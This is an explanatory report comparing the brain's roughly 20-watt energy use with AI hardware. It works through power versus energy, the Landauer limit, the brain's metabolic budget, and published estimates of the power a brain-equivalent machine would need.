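# Whether human-level AI could be as energy-efficient as the human brain

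## The question, the argument and the units

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centers used for artificial intelligence draw tens or hundreds of megawatts (millions of watts). People who compare these figures often conclude that evolution gave the brain an efficiency engineers will struggle to match. Some also argue that human-level AI, meaning a system that can do people's cognitive work at least as well as a competent person, might one day exist but use too much energy to replace anybody. The question involves neuroscience and computer engineering, and whether energy use would keep AI from replacing people also depends on prices.

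### Power and energy

The contrast is common in writing about AI. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (September 2026), notes that a reader's brain recognises letters, works out what they mean and holds a train of thought on roughly the power a lightbulb needs, while AI can require "vast computing infrastructure and energy" to reproduce a small fraction of that. Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, calculates that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 2.5 million brains at 20 watts each, and a campus of 100 to 200 megawatts as much as 5 to 10 million.

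The division is correct, but it doesn't measure efficiency, which depends on how much energy a given piece of work takes. A watt is a rate, one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, and is measured in joules or watt-hours (1 Wh = 3,600 J). Powell's figure compares an hour of running on each side but leaves out how much work each side did in that hour.

In an invented example, a person whose brain draws 20 W takes five hours to write a report, and a machine that draws 1,000 W writes an equally good one in six minutes. The brain uses 20 W × 5 h = 100 Wh, and the machine uses 1,000 W × 0.1 h = 100 Wh, so they use the same energy even though the machine draws fifty times the power. If the machine took an hour, it would use ten times the brain's energy. If it also wrote nine other reports for other people during that hour, it would again use 100 Wh per report.

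Data centres normally serve many people at once. According to Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, an ordinary chatbot answer takes about a third of a watt-hour, the energy a 20 W brain uses in one minute. At that rate, a 50-megawatt data centre could produce some 150 million answers an hour, if it did nothing else and the figure includes all the electricity the building draws. A short answer is much less work than a professional does in a day. Still, the same building could be described as drawing the power of 2.5 million brains or as using one brain-minute of energy per answer.

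A better version of the contrast holds the amount of work fixed. Spalding (2026), in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, quotes Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who said the brain performs the equivalent of a billion billion mathematical operations per second. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge needs 20 megawatts to reach that rate. If both do the same number of operations each second, a millionfold gap in power is also a millionfold gap in energy per operation. This comparison depends on the brain's figure, which is an estimate of what its activity would amount to in a computer's units rather than a direct measurement.

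### Three separate claims

Arguments about the brain's efficiency tend to slide between three claims:

- Human-level AI is possible.
- Machines could match the brain's energy efficiency, doing the same work for as few joules.
- Human-level AI would be practical as a replacement for people, so that somebody with work to do would have good reason to use it in place of a person.

Whether human-level AI is possible and whether it could be as energy-efficient as the brain are separate questions. A machine could do everything a competent person does but use a thousand times the energy. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that evolution typically makes things efficient and complicated even where a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. If he is right, the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI is hard to build. It is also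 possible that chips might match the brain's energy efficiency at every task both can do, while engineers still don't know how to build machines with other human abilities.

A machine's energy efficiency also doesn't determine whether it is practical. A 20 W machine might need hardware so expensive that no employer would buy it, or make rare mistakes so serious that no employer would trust it. A machine that used many times the brain's energy could still be good value. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy use. It nonetheless predicts that, once researchers understand how the brain works, brain-sized AI agents could run on ordinary chips at about 1 kilowatt (fifty times 20 watts) or less each, and describes this as cheap enough for the world to run a great many of them.

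The one strict dependence runs from replacement to possibility, since a machine that nobody can build cannot take over anyone's work.

### The argument from evolution

The case against practical human-level AI often comes from people who accept that such AI may arrive fairly soon. It starts from the brain's history and has the following steps.

1. Natural selection penalised energy use in brains.
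2. Selection came close to the best achievable design.
3. Engineers have no comparable search behind them, and no shortcut to what that search found.
4. A machine of equal ability will therefore use far more energy than a brain.

The first premise is close to textbook biology. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) state in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that an organism suffers if it chronically uses more energy than it takes in, and that selection eliminates such organisms over evolutionary time. This applies to the whole animal's energy use, though, and the brain accounts for only part of that.

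Premise 2 is much stronger. *Brain Efficiency* supports it with an estimate that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limits for a device of its size. The premise's implications for machines depend on what "achievable" means. If it means achievable with living cells, the premise doesn't limit silicon. If it means achievable by any physical device, no machine can be much more efficient than the brain, but one could still equal it, so the argument needs premise 3 to rule that out.

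Premise 3 rests on what this report calls evolutionary compression, the idea that natural selection packed the results of a very long search into a small genome and a low-power brain. Engineers would have to repeat that search or find a way around it. The obvious way around it is to study the brain, and the scientists who most admire its efficiency recommend this. Chiel and colleagues want industry and universities to mine neurobiology for energy-saving designs. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on "orders of magnitude less energy" than AI systems use, and they also conclude that engineers should borrow from the brain. The borrowing may fail, but neither paper supports the words "no shortcut".

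Premise 4 is a conclusion from the other three, but people also assert it separately, based on direct estimates. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. It comes from an earlier paper by Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (Coggan also co-wrote the 2026 article), and its benchmark is from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Premise 4 is about matching the brain's abilities, which is a different task from reproducing its machinery.

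Even if all four premises hold, "far more energy" is not yet "impractical". Write $E$ for the energy the machine uses on a task, $p$ for the price of a unit of energy, $C$ for the machine's other costs on that task, and $W$ for what it costs to have a person do it. On cost alone, the machine loses when

$$E\,p + C > W.$$

This inequality does not include the brain's 20 watts. An employer pays $W$, which is mostly wages, and the energy in a worker's food is a tiny part of it. So concluding that the machine is impractical requires a further premise, that the machine's energy use makes it cost more than a person. The ratio of the machine's energy use to the brain's, however large, does not establish this by itself.

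### Terms for brains and machines

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect crosses a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Riaz notes that the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, and the strength of a synapse determines how much an arriving spike affects the receiving cell. A synaptic operation is the effect of one spike arriving at one synapse.

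Artificial neural networks are loosely modelled on biological ones. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. People therefore often liken a synaptic operation to one multiplication and one addition. Chiel and colleagues think this comparison understates what biology does, because synapses and single cells can process information in ways that artificial units leave out.

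A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. FLOP/J, the number of operations per joule, measures energy efficiency and equals FLOP/s divided by power in watts. Frontier performs $10^{18}$ FLOP/s at 20 megawatts, which is $5 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/J.

Most AI arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that neural networks need. The best-known kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which was first made for video games, and another is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word.

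Training sets a model's weights. As *From Data to Drain* (Rizzatti, 2026) describes it, the system makes predictions, compares them with the right answers, adjusts its weights slightly and repeats this for months across thousands of processors. Inference is running the finished model, which happens with every request. A training run ends, so it uses a total amount of energy, but even specialists confuse energy with power here. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) opens by comparing the megawatt-hours that a large training run consumes with the brain's 20 watts. That comparison requires choosing a period over which to count the brain's energy use. One megawatt-hour would run a 20 W brain for 50,000 hours, a little under six years.

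Ordinary chips keep memory separate from the processor, so they use energy moving a model's weights between the two. Batching reduces the energy per request by serving many requests each time the weights are read. In an extreme case, *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a network the size of the brain would need about 1,000 GPUs of 2021 just to fit in memory, but that those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. At 1 kilowatt per copy, the whole installation would draw a megawatt. That is as much power as 50,000 brains use, but divided among the copies it is equivalent to 50 brains each. The brain avoids most of this data movement because it stores memories in the same synapses that do the processing. Neuromorphic hardware copies such features by keeping memory where the computation happens or sending signals only when something changes.

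Finally, every energy figure has a measurement boundary, which determines what the figure counts. For a machine, the boundary may be the chip, the server around it or the whole building with its cooling. For a person, it may be the brain, the body or an entire way of life. In the invented example, brain and machine tied at 100 Wh. Counting the writer's whole body, at say 100 W, raises the person's side to 500 Wh, and adding a fifth for cooling raises the machine's side to 120 Wh. Narrow and wide boundaries are both legitimate, but comparing a bare brain with a whole building, or a bare chip with a whole person, favours the side with the narrower boundary. Adolf complains of two common mistakes of this kind. Some writers compare a whole data-centre campus with a country without saying how much of the campus is running, and others measure the energy of one query on a half-idle server and multiply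 it by a billion users.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum price on one thing that any computer, living or built, may have to do, which is to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one. The laws of physics do not let the lost distinction vanish, so it passes into the surroundings, and heat goes with it. The least possible heat is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

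$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.381 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, reflects the two states of a bit. At body temperature, 310 K,

$$E_{\min} = 1.381\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 2.97\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}.$$

Twenty watts would pay for nearly $7 \times 10^{21}$ such erasures every second.

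Takahashi and Hayashi point out that Landauer's formula works as a benchmark only for a machine that reuses its memory and resets it each cycle. A machine supplied with blank memory from outside can, in principle, record as much as it likes with almost no heat inside the boundary, because the heat from blanking the memory was released elsewhere. Fast, reliable switching also takes more energy than the formula gives. *Brain Efficiency* notes that the bare value applies only to a bit that switches infinitely slowly or comes out wrong half the time, and for usable bits it assumes between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, roughly five to fifty times the limit at body temperature. That range is less firm than Landauer's formula, since a device can in principle recover some of the energy it spends on holding a bit steady. The limit also applies to each erasure and doesn't determine how many erasures a piece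 of thinking requires, in a brain or in a chip.

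## What the human brain spends its energy on

### Measuring the brain's power

Researchers measure how fast the brain uses fuel because they cannot meter its power as they would a server's. The fuel is almost entirely glucose, which cells break down to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the molecule that drives their pumps and other machinery. The standard method is positron emission tomography (PET), in which a person is injected with slightly altered, radioactive glucose. Brain cells take it up like ordinary glucose but cannot fully break it down, so it collects inside them, and the scanner shows where and how fast. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, notes that PET captures only the early stages of glucose use. The scans also miss the small amount of ATP that the brain makes from amino acids, according to Quanta Magazine's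 *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for a young adult's brain. Fully burned, a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules, so

$$\frac{0.077\ \text{g/min} \times 15{,}600\ \text{J/g}}{60\ \text{s/min}} \approx 20\ \text{W}.$$

The body's total energy use also gives an estimate of 20 W for the brain. An adult uses about 100 W averaged over a day, and the brain accounts for a fifth of that. *Power of a Human Brain*, a web page that collects such figures, also gives an estimate based on a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, which comes to 116 W for the body and 23 W for the brain. That is probably a little high, because the brain's 20% is a share of the energy the body uses at rest, and a day's food also fuels movement. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about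 17 W, which at 20% implies that the body uses 85 W at rest.

Other sources give lower figures. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 W. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, quotes the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who gives 10 W, and Ralph Merkle, who in 1989 assumed 10 W of "usable energy". The word "usable" may explain part of the spread, because cells capture only some of the energy in glucose as ATP and lose the rest as heat. At 30 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose and Sandberg's rounded $10^{-19}$ joules per ATP, 20 W of glucose yields about 13 W of ATP. Assuming slightly less energy per ATP brings the result close to 10 W. But Krauss says only that the brain uses about 10 W, so some of the low figures may be loose rounding.

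The glucose figure is the right one for comparisons with machines, because a chip's electricity use also includes all the energy it loses as heat. The true value could be a few watts below 20, but an error of that size hardly matters when the machine uses a thousand times as much power.

### Rest and hard thought

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and accounts for 20% of resting energy use. Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed thinking adds about 5% to what the brain uses at rest, which is less than one watt. *The restless brain* says the increase is often below 5% and credits the observation to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues, who made it in the mid-20th century.

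Energy use changes much more in single regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering display. But as the regions needed for a task become more active, others become less active, particularly the default mode network, a group of areas most active when a person isn't focused on anything external. In one experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, most of the change came when people started the task at its easy level, and making it harder added little.

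Maintenance accounts for only part of the brain's high energy use at rest. Neurons also keep signalling, partly to consolidate memories. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this background activity also keeps the brain ready to respond, and that a much less active brain would be slow to start a task.

The energy attributed to a piece of human work depends on whether one counts everything the brain uses or only the increase over rest. For an hour of hard thought, the total is up to 20 Wh, while the increase is only about 1 Wh. Counting only the increase would be like attributing to an AI request only the power a server draws above idle.

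### The energy budget

The brain spends much of its energy moving ions (electrically charged atoms) across cell membranes. A resting neuron keeps sodium mostly outside and potassium mostly inside, which maintains a voltage across its membrane called the resting potential. Both ions leak, so molecular pumps continuously move them back, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push out and two potassium ions they bring in.

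A spike adds to the pumps' work. Channels open all the way along the axon, the fibre that carries the spike to other cells, and sodium rushes in before potassium flows out. Where the axon meets another neuron, the spike lets in calcium, which triggers the release of a packet of chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving cell, letting in more sodium that the cell's pumps have to remove. Neighbouring cells use ATP to collect and recycle the glutamate. Cells also spend energy on housekeeping, such as building proteins and membranes and moving material around inside the cell.

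*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how much energy each signaling process uses in rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies, their local wiring and most synapses. The estimate is based on how many ions each process moves and how much ATP it takes to move them back. By this estimate, spikes use 47% of the energy and the effects of glutamate on receiving cells use 34%.

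Later work reversed that order. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy-demanding sites, the 2001 budget based the energy use of a spike on the squid giant axon. Sodium and potassium channels in that axon are open together for a while, so much of the sodium that enters merely cancels the potassium that leaves. The two flows overlap much less in mammals. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the older calculations also underestimated how often synapses release transmitter. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* reports a revision by Harris and colleagues (2012) in which the share for spikes falls to 22% and the share for currents in the receiving cell rises to about half.

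The table compares four budgets. The two rodent columns leave out housekeeping, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the human ones.

| Use of energy | Rodent, Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent, revised, in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* | Human cortex, Lennie | Grey matter, Jamadar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 22% | 13%, together with receiving-cell currents | 9% |
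| Currents in receiving cells | 34% | about 50% | included above | 49% (synaptic transmission) |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| Transmitter recycling and calcium | 3% (recycling only) | not given | under 2% | 12% |
| Housekeeping | left out | left out | about half | 11% |

The last two columns differ widely because Lennie gives spikes and synaptic currents a much smaller share and housekeeping a much larger one. His housekeeping figure comes from experiments in which blocking the sodium pump with a drug cut energy use by about half. He took this to mean that the other half has little to do with signalling. The budget is also different in white matter, the bundles of long-distance axons, where signalling takes only 18% of the energy and the resting potential takes 58%.

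### A ceiling on the firing rate

Lennie used his energy budget to estimate how often neurons in the human cortex can fire. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, which produces $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ molecules of ATP a minute. Half of that, $1.7 \times 10^{21}$, powers the ion pumps. Maintaining the resting potentials of all the neurons and their supporting cells takes $1.3 \times 10^{21}$, which leaves $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ for restoring the ions that spikes move.

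He then worked out the price of a spike. A human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and makes about 17,500 synapses. Sending one spike down that axon and through those synapses costs some $2.4 \times 10^{9}$ molecules of ATP, of which $2.2 \times 10^{9}$ goes on pumping. With $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ neurons, the affordable average rate is

$$\frac{3.9\times10^{20}}{60 \times 1.9\times10^{10} \times 2.2\times10^{9}} \approx 0.16\ \text{spikes per second per neuron},$$

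or one spike every six seconds. At an average of 1.8 spikes a second the cortex alone would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 it would need more than the whole body.

The 0.16 figure comes from subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so it's sensitive to both. If the pumps take 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate drops to 0.02; if they take 60%, it rises to 0.30. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to allow more spikes, he got 0.94. The later correction to the energy used per spike also raises the estimate. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a revised rodent figure of $1.19 \times 10^{8}$ ATP per action potential, about a third of the value Lennie scaled up for humans. The same reduction in human axons would put the ceiling near 0.23. Magnetic resonance measurements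 of glutamate turnover suggest a still higher rate, roughly 1.2 signals a second in the awake human cortex. A reasonable range is therefore from a few tenths of a spike to about one spike per second, and this range affects any estimate of how much the brain computes.

### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget differently. They separated the energy used for computation, by which they mean roughly a neuron's work in combining its inputs, from the energy used to send the result to other neurons by spikes and transmitter release. The abstract of a preprint of this work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, reports that the cortex uses 0.1 W of ATP for computation and 3.5 W for long-distance communication.

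These add up to far less than 20 W, but they cover only the ATP used in the cortex, while 20 W is the energy in the glucose used by the whole brain. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's glucose, or about 9 W, which yields 5 to 6 W of ATP at the conversion rate above. Levy and Calvert's 3.6 W fits within that and leaves some energy for upkeep.

The ratio is less certain than its precision suggests. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 W and communication at just over 20 times as much. The ratio also depends on where the line between computation and communication is drawn. The revised rodent budget attributes half the signalling energy to currents in receiving cells. Those currents seem to be mostly computation by Levy and Calvert's definition, so the two accounts are hard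 to reconcile. In both, the brain uses a great deal of energy to get signals from one cell to the next, so a design that sends fewer signals, or sends them over shorter distances, would save a large part of the total.

### How the brain saves energy

Most of the brain's neurons are nearly silent at any moment. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, Lennie's ceiling on the average firing rate allows only one cortical neuron in 312 to send one at a given time, provided all the others are silent. He thinks the fraction is between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 even when the visual cortex is working hard.

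Keeping few neurons active at once can save energy. Suppose a group of neurons has to distinguish 128 objects. Seven neurons are enough if each can be on or off, since $2^7 = 128$, but on average 3.5 of them will be active. A sparser code uses 128 neurons, one for each object, with only one active at a time. Suppose also that a neuron uses 1 unit of energy to stay at rest for a fifth of a second and another 100 to send a strong signal, which is close to Lennie's estimate. The seven-neuron code then uses 3.5 × 100 + 7 = 357 units, and the sparse code uses 100 + 128 = 228. If a signal took only 10 units, the seven-neuron code would use less energy, 42 units against 138. The sparse code therefore saves energy only when signaling takes much more energy than resting. In models that Lennie cites, coding is most energy-efficient when between 1% and 4% of neurons are active.

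Sparse firing also requires a way to allocate energy among neurons. Lennie calculates that if 3% of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once. He suggests that attention exists partly to ration this activity.

Low firing rates save energy more directly, because each spike a neuron doesn't send saves the energy that its axon and every synapse along it would have used. Low rates are especially important in human neurons. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat's, yet a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. A neuron can also convey information through the timing of its spikes. *Making BREAD* (Krichmar, Severa and colleagues, 2018), a survey of biological ideas for low-power AI, describes evidence that the nervous system can respond to a disturbance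 by shifting the timing of spikes without increasing their number.

Synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, which also saves energy because no sodium then enters the receiving cell to be pumped out again. These failures lose less information than one might expect, because the receiving neuron adds up thousands of inputs before it fires (about 2,000 to 2,500 successful ones in Levy and Calvert's model), and its occasional spikes could not pass on everything in those inputs anyway. Lennie assumed that half of all transmissions fail, and calculated that a failure rate of 80% would raise the firing rate the brain's energy supply can sustain from 0.16 to 0.24 spikes per second, while a rate of 20% would lower it to 0.12. Recordings near body temperature suggest failure rates below 20% when spikes are infrequent, so this saving may be smaller in human cortex than his main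 estimate implies.

Wiring also uses a lot of energy. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about four kilometres of axon. The energy needed to send a spike through an unmyelinated axon is proportional to the axon's surface area, so a connection half as long uses half as much. Most connections are therefore local, and only a small number of heavily connected hub regions have long ones. Krichmar and colleagues note that any two neurons are still only a few steps apart. Packing the wiring in three dimensions shortens it further. Many long axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulator that speeds up spikes and reduces the area across which ions flow. The senses also compress what they send. In the eye, some 100 million light receptors feed an optic nerve of a million fibres.

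The brain also saves energy by storing memories in the synapses that use them, which avoids most of the data transfer between memory and processor in an ordinary chip. According to *Neuromorphic engineering*, loading one byte from a separate memory chip takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition. At a synapse, the arriving spike acts directly on the stored strength. Based on Lennie's numbers, the receiving cell uses about $1.4 \times 10^{5}$ ATP molecules, or around $10^{-14}$ joules, for each successful transmission, which includes both reading the memory and applying it.

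Keeping the memory does take energy, however. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. This figure includes signalling, but a synapse still uses much of this energy when it is inactive.

The brain also saves energy by sending signals slowly. In an axon without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as thick, with four times the surface area and about four times the energy use per spike. Axons in the human cortex are mostly very thin, averaging 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre across. Similarly, a membrane that lets more ions leak responds faster, but the cell uses more energy pumping them back. The brain makes up for its slow parts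 by running a very large number of them in parallel.

Much of the case for these savings rests on models. Jamadar and colleagues say the broader claim that evolution has balanced energy against performance across species also rests largely on models, and they call for new experiments. Calculating that sparse firing or unreliable synapses would save energy doesn't prove that natural selection favoured them for that reason.

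### Evidence that energy was scarce

Natural selection would have favored an energy-efficient brain only if energy was scarce. The strongest evidence for this from human development concerns childhood, when the brain uses a far larger share of the body's energy than it does later. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined PET measurements of glucose use with MRI measurements of brain size from birth to adulthood. The brain's demand peaked at around age five, at the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of its total use. Children's bodies grew most slowly when their brains needed the most glucose, which suggests that the brain and bodily growth compete for energy.

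The study compared children of different ages, so it could not show that the brain's demand for energy causes the slow growth. A young brain also uses some of its glucose as building material, so 66% probably overstates how much it burns. Even so, a child's brain clearly needs a lot of energy, which parents have to provide as food.

In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) modelled how many hours a day primates need to feed, given their body size and number of neurons. On a raw diet like that of other apes, a 70-kilogram primate with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, would have to eat for more than nine hours a day, longer than seems sustainable. They argued that great apes therefore have to trade neurons for body size, and that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking,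 which makes more of the energy in food available. The calculation assumes that early humans gathered and ate raw food about as efficiently as living apes do. Eating meat or pounding plants with tools would have relaxed the limit without fire.

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey and colleagues (2022) tested how food scarcity affects the brain. They restricted the food of male mice until they had lost about 15% of their weight, then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. Synaptic currents were weaker and used 29% less ATP. The neurons fired as often as before because they had become easier to excite, but they responded less selectively. Their tuning to the angle of a line was 32% broader, and the mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, restored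 the precision.

The experiment covers a few weeks in one area of the mouse brain, and a follow-up from the same laboratory found no significant saving in females. But it shows that a mammal's cortex can cut its energy use when food runs short, and that it loses accuracy as a result. The visual cortex of a well-fed mouse therefore uses more energy than it has to, and the extra energy gives the mouse finer vision, so selection cannot have been minimising energy use alone.

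## Estimates based on counting the brain's computations

Several well-known estimates of the power that human-level AI would need come from one short calculation. The author assigns the brain a number of operations per second, $N$, finds the energy $e$ that a chip uses for each operation, and multiplies the two:

$$P = N \times e$$

Engineers know $e$ fairly well. An accelerator that performs $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 1,000 W, which is roughly the rating of Nvidia's B200 chip, uses $5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, or half a picojoule, per operation. The Frontier supercomputer uses about 20 picojoules, forty times as much, partly because it works with longer, more precise numbers.

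Estimates of $N$ differ far more. Carlsmith (2020) collected many of them in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain. Paul Thagard (2002) counted both neurons and proteins as processors. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at various levels of detail, down to the random behaviour of single molecules. The table assumes the same half-picojoule chip for each estimate.

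| What the estimate counts | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The retina, scaled up (Moravec) | $10^{14}$ | 50 W |
| Spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $10^{18}$ | 500 kW |
| Proteins (Thagard) | $10^{21}$ | 500 MW |
| The cell's metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $10^{25}$ | 5 TW |
| Single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $10^{43}$ | $5 \times 10^{30}$ W |

The last figure is more than ten thousand times the Sun's power output. Experts have not narrowed the range much. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lies somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million.

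### Krauss's 120 years

Lawrence Krauss used this kind of calculation to explain why he didn't share most worries about AI. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts) with 2015 technology, which was within a factor of two of humanity's entire power consumption. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, so the gap was a factor of $10^{12}$.

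Krauss then estimated how long engineers would need to close the gap. The number of calculations per watt had been doubling about every three years. Since $2^{40}$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, the gap amounts to 40 doublings, or 120 years at that rate, so computers would match the brain's efficiency around 2135. He doubted that engineers could achieve 40 doublings without changing how computers work, though he saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

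Krauss doesn't give the number of operations behind his 10 TW figure. Sandberg, whose 2016 paper was partly a reply, calculated it from the power. At 25 nanojoules per operation, his estimate for the average computer then in use, 10 TW would power $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second. With GPUs that used 1 nanojoule per operation, it would power $10^{22}$. Among the published estimates Sandberg had surveyed, only Thagard's protein count came close. He added that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. On Krauss's figure, such a GPU would have about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity, but speech recognition is surely a larger share of what a brain does. He wrote that assuming a number of operations and then calculating their energy use "will give you any answer you want".

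The 120-year estimate is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Sandberg cites a doubling time of 1.57 years, which alone cuts the wait to 63 years. If the brain's tasks need $10^{15}$ operations per second, a machine built from those 1-nanojoule GPUs would draw 1 megawatt. Matching a 10 W brain would then take 17 doublings, or about 26 years at Sandberg's rate. Progress since then has been closer to that rate than to Krauss's. A leading GPU of 2015 used 40 picojoules per operation, about eighty times as much as the half-picojoule chip. Efficiency has therefore doubled more than six times in roughly a decade, compared with three times at Krauss's rate, although part of the gain comes from the switch to shorter numbers.

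Sandberg's larger objection is that a machine need not perform the same operations as a person to reach the same result. Sorting or adding up a thousand numbers takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. In that hour a 20 W brain uses 72,000 J, while a 100 W processor that finishes in ten microseconds uses 0.001 J. The person's neurons are active throughout, but human thought handles numbers slowly and redundantly, taking seconds for each step. A machine that reproduced all that neural activity would lose this advantage.

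Even models of neurons can often leave out detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion currents in a neuron, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13, and Sandberg thinks it may be enough to get the right behaviour.

None of this proves that human-level AI will use little energy. Computers are unusually well suited to arithmetic, so we can infer little from the example about how many operations a machine would need to manage a team or negotiate a contract. Sandberg treats the brain's energy use only as proof that a system that efficient can exist. Other systems might need far less energy, or far more, to do the same mental tasks.

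### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

The estimate that Chiel and colleagues cite comes from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). In that paper, Stiefel and Coggan doubt that FLOP/s is a sensible unit for a nervous system, so they compare the brain with a detailed computer simulation of brain tissue, in four steps.

1. The Blue Brain Project's supercomputer drew 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. One second of brain activity took more than eight hours of computing, which makes the simulation about 30,000 times slower than nature. The energy was 270,000 W × 28,800 s, or about $7.8 \times 10^{9}$ J.
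2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 MW. A human brain has a thousand times as many again, which brings the power to 2.7 GW.
3. A human brain uses 12 W. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that it is $9 \times 10^{8}$ times as energy-efficient as the computer.
4. The computer would still run 30,000 times too slowly. Multiplying by $3 \times 10^{4}$ gives a final ratio of $2.7 \times 10^{13}$.

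Step 3 contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives about $2.25 \times 10^{8}$. The published figure is four times that, which would be right only if the brain used 3 W. With the correct ratio, step 4 gives about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$. Dividing the paper's figure for the energy needed to simulate one second of human thought, $7.7 \times 10^{13}$ J, by the 12 J a real brain uses in that second gives about the same number.

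The ratio then goes into an equation for the power that an artificial superintelligence would need:

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

$E_{\text{brain}}$ is 12 W, and $f$ is the efficiency ratio from step 4. $G$ is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to beat, and $s$ is the margin by which it has to beat them. Stiefel and Coggan set $s$ at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With all 8 billion people included,

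$$12\ \text{W} \times 2.7\times10^{13} \times 8\times10^{9} \times 3 \approx 7.8\times10^{24}\ \text{W}.$$

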